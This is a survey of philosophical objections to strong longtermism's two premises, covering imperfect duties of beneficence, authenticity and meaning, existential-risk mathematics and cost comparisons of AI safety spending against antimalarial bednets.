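Unruh's objection in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a 2025 chapter in the volume that Greaves and colleagues edited, does not depend on who will exist. Under P1, doing the most good is the default, and prerogatives are exceptions that allow us to do less when the sacrifice would be too great. Unruh holds that deontologists can reject this default. She defends the view that beneficence is an imperfect duty, so we must help others often enough but can choose whom to help and how. On this view, we have no general duty to do what is best for others, even when it would require little sacrifice.

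This view draws on David Wiggins's criticism of Ross. Ross counted promoting intrinsic value among our prima facie duties, but he also complained that consequentialism ignores the "highly personal character of duty". Wiggins thinks this complaint applies to Ross's own account of beneficence. A beneficent person helps a particular individual or promotes a particular cause, rather than simply aiming to increase the amount of good in the world. Most duties of beneficence arise from who we are, whom we could help and the causes we have already committed ourselves to, such as education or music.

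Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends P1, accepts that we should care about individuals and not about a total. But he argues that if we care equally about each individual and make sensible trade-offs between them, we will choose what does the most good. He also thinks that Unruh misapplies Wiggins's remark that beneficence is limited "by its true nature". Wiggins was denying that we have any reason of beneficence to commit atrocities for the greater good, and P1 sets such cases aside.

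Chappell's main argument against latitude is a series of cases about buttons. Someone is drowning, and your finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. It would hardly be decent to refuse to press it because the rescue would not advance music, the cause you have committed yourself to. Now suppose there is a second button that supports the arts, and pressing either button disables the other. Some people may think that you can now let the person drown. But if the first button would instead prevent a genocide, choosing the arts would clearly be indecent again.

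These cases make it hard to believe in unlimited latitude. It would be strange to let people die when saving them requires no sacrifice, and the freedom to favour our own causes seems to shrink as the stakes rise. But the people in the examples already exist and have very strong claims to rescue. Unruh could accept a strict duty to rescue them while keeping latitude over other ways of doing good. The button cases also don't show that a donor must choose a near-best charity over one that does half as much good.

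Latitude is also easier to defend for individuals than for governments, which have no personal commitments, such as one to music, that could justify it. Barrett (2022), in *Social Beneficence*, argues that even justice does not typically outweigh beneficence in institutional settings, because of the stakes. If so, Unruh's objection may be a better defence for private donors than for finance ministries.

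### A weaker "ought"

Chappell also suggests reading P1 as a claim about what good deliberation would recommend, rather than about duty. Good people want to choose well, not just meet their minimum obligations, especially when the stakes are high. We draw the same distinction in ordinary speech. In John Broome's example, you ought to try a mangosteen if you have never had one, but it would be an exaggeration to say you are obliged to.

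Unruh anticipates this move. If helping the present and helping the future both go beyond our duty, she finds it unclear what difference the stakes make, and saving resources for the future seems to be one of many ways to be beneficent. Chappell answers that this overlooks how much better some of those ways are than others. Many people assume that they have more reason to help the present, and discovering that they do not would be important.

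A drawback of the weaker reading is that it lets a longtermist tell a donor to a local museum that a far better option was available, but not that the donor did anything wrong. The reading also fits poorly with what Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021. In defending P1, they say that people are sometimes "required" to fight or vote, and they discuss society's "obligations" on climate change. The condition about prerogatives would also lose much of its point, because people who are permitted to do less than the best can still have good reason to choose the best.

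But this version is compatible with much of what the critics say. Mogensen himself allows that perhaps Hiroko ought to wait even though she is not required to. Someone could accept the Non-Requiring View and still believe that good deliberation favours the far future.

### Reasons to care less about the far future

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Stefan Riedener also challenges the weaker reading. He argues that we often have most reason to help people alive now or in the next few centuries, even when helping the far future would do more good.

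He does not think distance in time matters in itself. If we valued each year's benefits at 99.99% of the previous year's, our interests would count more than 10^43 times as much as those of people a million years from now. And if the universe were going to freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow. Special relationships also do little to justify discounting the interests of future people. We owe more to friends than to strangers, but strangers still matter a great deal, and a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost anything.

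Riedener instead makes two assumptions. One is that a good life consists at least partly in a range of objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, not just in pleasure or satisfied desires. The other is that life in the far future will be radically different from ours, in ways we can barely imagine or influence.

His argument from authenticity begins with Leah, who teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and does not really believe what she teaches. Her life is inauthentic because she acts on a value she does not appreciate. We would be in a similar position if we worked for the good of people whose art and relationships would baffle us. We could want their lives to go well, but we would not know what that involves. Giving to Oxfam is different because we understand the kinds of good we are trying to provide, even though we don't know exactly whom we will help.

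In the argument from meaning, Egan donates sperm, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani, whom she raises lovingly. Imani's good life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's because it reflects Djamila's care and character. This is true even if Egan could have predicted how well Imani's life would go. Our influence on someone a million years from now would be even more accidental than Egan's influence on Imani.

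Riedener argues that these considerations need not be self-indulgent, even when so many lives are at stake. In Riedener's example, Kaya, a talented Eritrean politician, could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms. She may stay in politics out of concern for Eritrean schools rather than for herself. If she instead based every choice on its far-future effects, she would become alienated from everything she can appreciate or directly affect.

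Riedener sees that giving future people less weight would not be enough, because even at a hundred-thousandth of the normal weight they could outweigh everyone alive. He therefore concludes that in some contexts no number of far-future people should take priority, though he does not say exactly which ones. He accepts that we should do much more for the far future than we do now, and that saving quadrillions of people alive today could demand almost anything of us.

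Riedener's case is weaker where the future good is familiar. We understand very well why agony and early death are bad, and we can want to spare future people both even if we don't understand their music. Riedener also considers the possibility that life will stay much as it is. Even if the chance of this is only one in 10,000, longtermists could still affect 100 billion people like us in expectation. He replies that the probability may be far lower, and that the argument from meaning would still apply.

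His leading example is the United States, which he thinks should spend more on AI safety while also prioritizing help for Ukraine. But authenticity and meaning are features of a person's life, and a state may not have a life in that sense. They give Kaya a reason to stay in politics, but they are less useful for deciding how to spend the national budget if she wins.

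## Are the stakes high and the obstacles small? The second premise and AI risk

P1 applies only when the stakes are very high and the obstacles are small, and P2 is the claim that today's most important decisions meet both conditions. The axiological thesis only compares options, so we have to estimate the size of the stakes separately.

### What $100 can do

Greaves and MacAskill use antimalarial bednets as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For the far future, they use three estimates of the expected number of people:

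- **10^14** if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century.
- **10^18** if, for example, we give a one-in-a-billion chance to a future in which humanity settles the solar system.
- **10^24** as their main estimate. They think any reasonable estimate is at least this high, because even a small chance of an enormous future dominates the average.

Their calculation for AI has four steps:

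1. There is at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as human extinction or worse.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.
3. So $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.
4. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk by 10^-12.

Multiplying this reduction by the number of future people gives the value of the money in lives saved. The same method works for pandemics and asteroids:

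| Use of $100 | Reduction in risk | Lives, if 10^24 future people | Lives, if 10^18 | Lives, if 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 10^-12 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 2 × 10^-16 | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 3 × 10^-19 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Pandemic prevention, asteroid detection and work on AI risk all do better than bednets on the two higher population figures. On the lowest figure, pandemic prevention falls just short of the 0.025 lives for bednets, and asteroid detection falls far short. Only work on AI risk still exceeds the bednets figure, by a factor of 4,000.

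Readers who do not want to rely on space settlement or conscious machines must rely on the AI estimate, which has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figures draw on estimated impact rates and the cost of searching the sky, but Greaves and MacAskill concede there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI. They set the 0.1% figure well below typical expert estimates of 1–10%, and the 1% figure is their own judgement.

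Reducing AI risk has one advantage over the other two causes. An AI system that seized power, or a dictator who used one to rule indefinitely, might leave a huge population living badly. Preventing this would be valuable even if there is nothing good about adding happy people to the world.

### What if the danger never passes?

These estimates multiply a reduction in this century's risk by the value of the whole expected future. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad shows how much the result depends on what happens after this century. Suppose every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/*r* centuries in total, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth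 only one century of human life.

Many people who worry about AI also think that existential risk is high overall. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk were a constant 20% per century and humanity survived this century, it could expect to last five centuries in total, with about 50 billion lives instead of 10^14. On the 2021 figures, $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.05 lives. This is still twice as many as bednets save, but only 0.04 of the 0.05 would be in later centuries. Strong longtermism requires far-future benefits to be many times greater than near-future ones, and in this case they would not be.

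Longtermists can reply that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving, but if it will last a year, it makes more sense to enjoy the time that is left.

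Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, wealth or settling other planets would reduce the risk quickly enough. A few colonists on Mars could do little to stop a superintelligent machine that already controlled the Earth. But he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by bringing civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. So his objection is less complete for AI than for other risks.

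Longtermists also do not need to be confident that the danger will pass. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain that existential risk will never fall close to zero. If there is a 1% chance of a future with 10^14 people, $100 spent on AI safety is still worth about one life, or 40 times as much as the same amount spent on bednets.

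Pandemic prevention does worse. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks Greaves and MacAskill's model. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic achieves less if something else is likely to wipe out humanity soon afterwards, and spending today probably cannot reduce the risk in distant centuries. If the overall risk is 20% per century and only reductions in this century's risk count, saving a year of life costs between $35,000 and $3.1 million on the two methods that Greaves and MacAskill use, compared with about $100 for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill's own calculation also counts only this century's risk reduction, but it does not allow for the other dangers.

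### Are the AI figures out of date?

The 0.1% figure was conservative even in 2021. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk from AI by 2070 above 10%. AI was advancing faster than forecasters expected, and none of these estimates reflects the rapid progress since then.

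The spending figures are just as old. In 2020, the only major foundation that focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. As spending grows, donors fund the best opportunities first, so the next $100 does less good. Greaves and MacAskill say neglectedness is crucial to their argument, and they are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

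In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) consider a model with logarithmic returns, in which a hundredfold increase in spending makes the next dollar a hundredth as useful. If spending on AI safety had grown by this much, but the chance of catastrophe were 5% instead of 0.1%, the two changes would largely cancel out. On the lowest population figure, $100 would be worth 50 lives instead of 100.

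This assumes that $1 billion would originally have averted 1% of catastrophes, an estimate that is harder to update. A larger or more imminent danger may also be harder to avert, so a higher risk does not automatically make safety spending more effective. But the result would hold even if the 1% estimate were far too optimistic. With the original 0.1% risk and 10^14 future people, AI spending matches bednets if $1 billion averts 0.00025% of catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to adopt assumptions pessimistic enough to make bednets better, though they admit this is contentious.

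### Tiny chances for donors and societies

Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people think it would be fanatical to require the gamble. Greaves and MacAskill think this objection is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

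They respond with a sequence of gambles from Beckstead and Thomas, in which each gamble has a slightly lower chance of success than the one before but a much larger prize. If you always accept a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize, you end up accepting a tiny chance of an enormous one. To avoid this without giving up transitivity, you have to refuse at some point, however much larger the next prize is, which also seems unreasonable.

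The problem is less serious for a society than for an individual donor. On the 2021 figures, spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Cycling 35 miles carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet nobody thinks it is fanatical to wear a helmet. But a donor who gives $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion, which is ten times the donor's chance.

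Treating donors and societies differently is awkward, because 100,000 of these donations add up to $1 billion. If each donor is permitted to ignore their own tiny chance, together they could fail to fund a programme that society ought to fund. Perhaps donors should consider what they can achieve as a group. Otherwise, P2 is easier to defend for governments and large foundations than for individuals. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) also suggests that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions.

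### How much stands in the way?

The other half of P2, that the obstacles are small, is easiest to accept when a donor has already decided how much to give. Moving $10,000 from one charity to another leaves the donor no poorer and violates nobody's rights. The main obstacle is the donor's attachment to a particular cause, which matters more if, as Unruh holds, we may choose whom to help.

Choosing a career can require a larger sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill imagine Adam, a graduate who can become either a development economist or an AI safety researcher. Either career would let him help others, so he may not mind which he chooses. But if he has always wanted to be a cellist, AI safety research would be a much greater sacrifice. As Greaves and MacAskill reply, such sacrifices may fall far short of anything an absolute prerogative would protect. But spending 40 years in a job you dislike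 is still a lot to ask, even though it is much less bad than losing your life.

P1 is harder to apply to how much to give. Suppose a donor could give up to $50,000 a year, and each dollar does about the same amount of good. If near-best means at least 90% of the maximum, she has to give at least $45,000. If her prerogative to keep the money is too important for morality to require this, P1 does not apply, and the argument does not require her to give anything. Greaves and MacAskill say that even if morality's demands are limited, most people in rich countries are nowhere near the limit, so we ought to do a lot more for the far future. This is plausible, but it does not follow from P1 as stated. They would need a further principle, such as a duty to do nearly as much good as possible within the limit.

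Mogensen argues in "Moral demands and the far future" (2020) that the far future also makes it harder to set such a limit. Southan, in *Paper summary*, describes problems with two common proposals. The first lets people give extra weight to their own interests, but to favour ourselves over the far future, we might have to count our own lives a hundred million times as much as future ones. The second requires each person to do only what would be their fair share if everyone helped. This reduces what we owe to the global poor, because more people would share the work. But if all future generations also did their part, the future would probably be longer and better, and we would have even more reason to protect it.

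Mogensen is mainly concerned with utilitarianism. In *What does the future ask of us?*, a talk on the same subject, he suggests that utilitarianism may rule out any obligation to help people who are badly off today. But P2 has a similar problem. On the main population estimate, $100 is worth a trillion lives, which would outweigh our own interests at almost any finite weight we gave them. If a prerogative is "comparatively minor" whenever the stakes outweigh it, P2 is easy to satisfy but extremely demanding. An absolute limit would avoid this, but then P2 would be false whenever a near-best option exceeded the limit.

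### What should a society spend?

Greaves and Tarsney show how difficult this question is with a simple model. They assume that the world spends 0.001% of its income, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, and that the only alternative is present consumption. Both have logarithmic returns. The best level of spending then depends on how much more good the next dollar does if it goes to reducing risk instead of to people in extreme poverty:

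| Value of the next dollar, compared with giving it to the poorest | Best share of world income for reducing risk |
|---|---|
| 10 times as high | About 0.25% |
| 10,000 times as high | About 71% |

Spending 0.25% of world income would be a minor sacrifice. Spending 71% would leave about $3,570 per person per year for everything else, so the prerogatives against it hardly seem minor. On the 2021 estimate, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets even with the lowest population figure. With that ratio, the same model implies that the best share of world income to spend is about half.

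A large shift of resources toward protecting the future need not be bleak. Greaves and Tarsney describe one society in which most people work to prevent catastrophes and little money is left for healthcare or the arts. In another, narrow safety projects soon run into diminishing returns, and the best way to protect the future is to invest in good government, education and prosperity. They find the first society somewhat less plausible, because people would probably burn out or rebel.

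Greaves and Tarsney also distinguish *minimal longtermism*, which the standard argument supports, from a more ambitious *expansive longtermism*. On the minimal view, some key decision-makers should direct significantly more resources to risks from technologies such as AI. On the expansive view, there are many other ways to improve the far future, they matter in nearly every decision, and this will remain true even if the world spends vastly more on them. They find a few other opportunities promising, including investing money for future philanthropists and encouraging space settlement, but are less sure that the far future should guide everyday choices. A cheaper breakfast leaves more money to donate, but the effect on the far future may be too small and indirect to matter more than enjoying the meal.

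P2 is easier to defend on the minimal view, because that view covers only a few decisions and may require only modest spending. On the expansive view, even choosing what to eat for breakfast could be a high-stakes decision.

### Atrocities and paralysis

If the far future matters so much, one might worry that it could justify atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill consider whether the French Revolution's contribution to liberal democracy could justify the guillotine. They argue that it could not, because constraints against such acts may be absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

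P1's condition about side-constraints already excludes atrocities. The second reason helps explain why this condition rarely prevents P1 from applying to ordinary decisions. If a decent option is nearly as good as a terrible one, we can choose a near-best option without doing anything terrible. But the claim is only that such a decent option is usually available, and there could be none in a particular case.

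Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) raise a less obvious problem for P2 in *The paralysis argument*. Even trivial actions can affect who is born in the far future, and so lead to harms and benefits that nobody can foresee. If constraints against doing harm cover these effects, almost anything we do may violate them, and we should try to do as little as possible. This absurd conclusion follows from standard constraints unless non-consequentialists can explain why unforeseeable harms don't count. If they can't, donating to AI safety faces the same serious side-constraint as everything else.

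Mogensen and MacAskill think the most promising response is to accept a highly demanding duty to help others, with a focus on the long term. This would support the conclusion of the stakes-sensitivity argument. But someone who needs that argument to be convinced of the duty cannot assume the duty to defend P2.

### If catastrophe could come within our lifetimes

The case for AI safety may not depend on the far future. On the 2021 figures, $100 reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10^-12. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, that saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third of what bednets achieve. But if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and $1 billion still averts 1% of that risk, $100 saves 0.4 lives, or 16 times as many as bednets. The two save the same number of lives when the chance is about 0.3%.

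Shulman and Thornley make a similar case to governments, using the cost-benefit methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution:

1. They combine Ord's estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. This gives at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade.
2. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one this decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
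3. They estimate that a set of measures costing less than $400 billion would reduce the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so the measures would be worthwhile even if nobody else counted. This result depends heavily on the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley consider it conservative and think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

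Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should ask governments only for a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A policy based on the overwhelming value of future lives could justify building sealed underground colonies and cutting pensions and medical care to pay for them. Voters would not accept this, and Shulman and Thornley believe that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

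If Shulman and Thornley are right, the stakes-sensitivity argument adds little to the case for the first few hundred billion dollars of spending. It matters more for projects that would do little for people alive today, such as refuges designed to help survivors rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay. The stakes-sensitivity argument implies that citizens could have a duty to pay for them even if they are unwilling, provided the sacrifice is comparatively minor.
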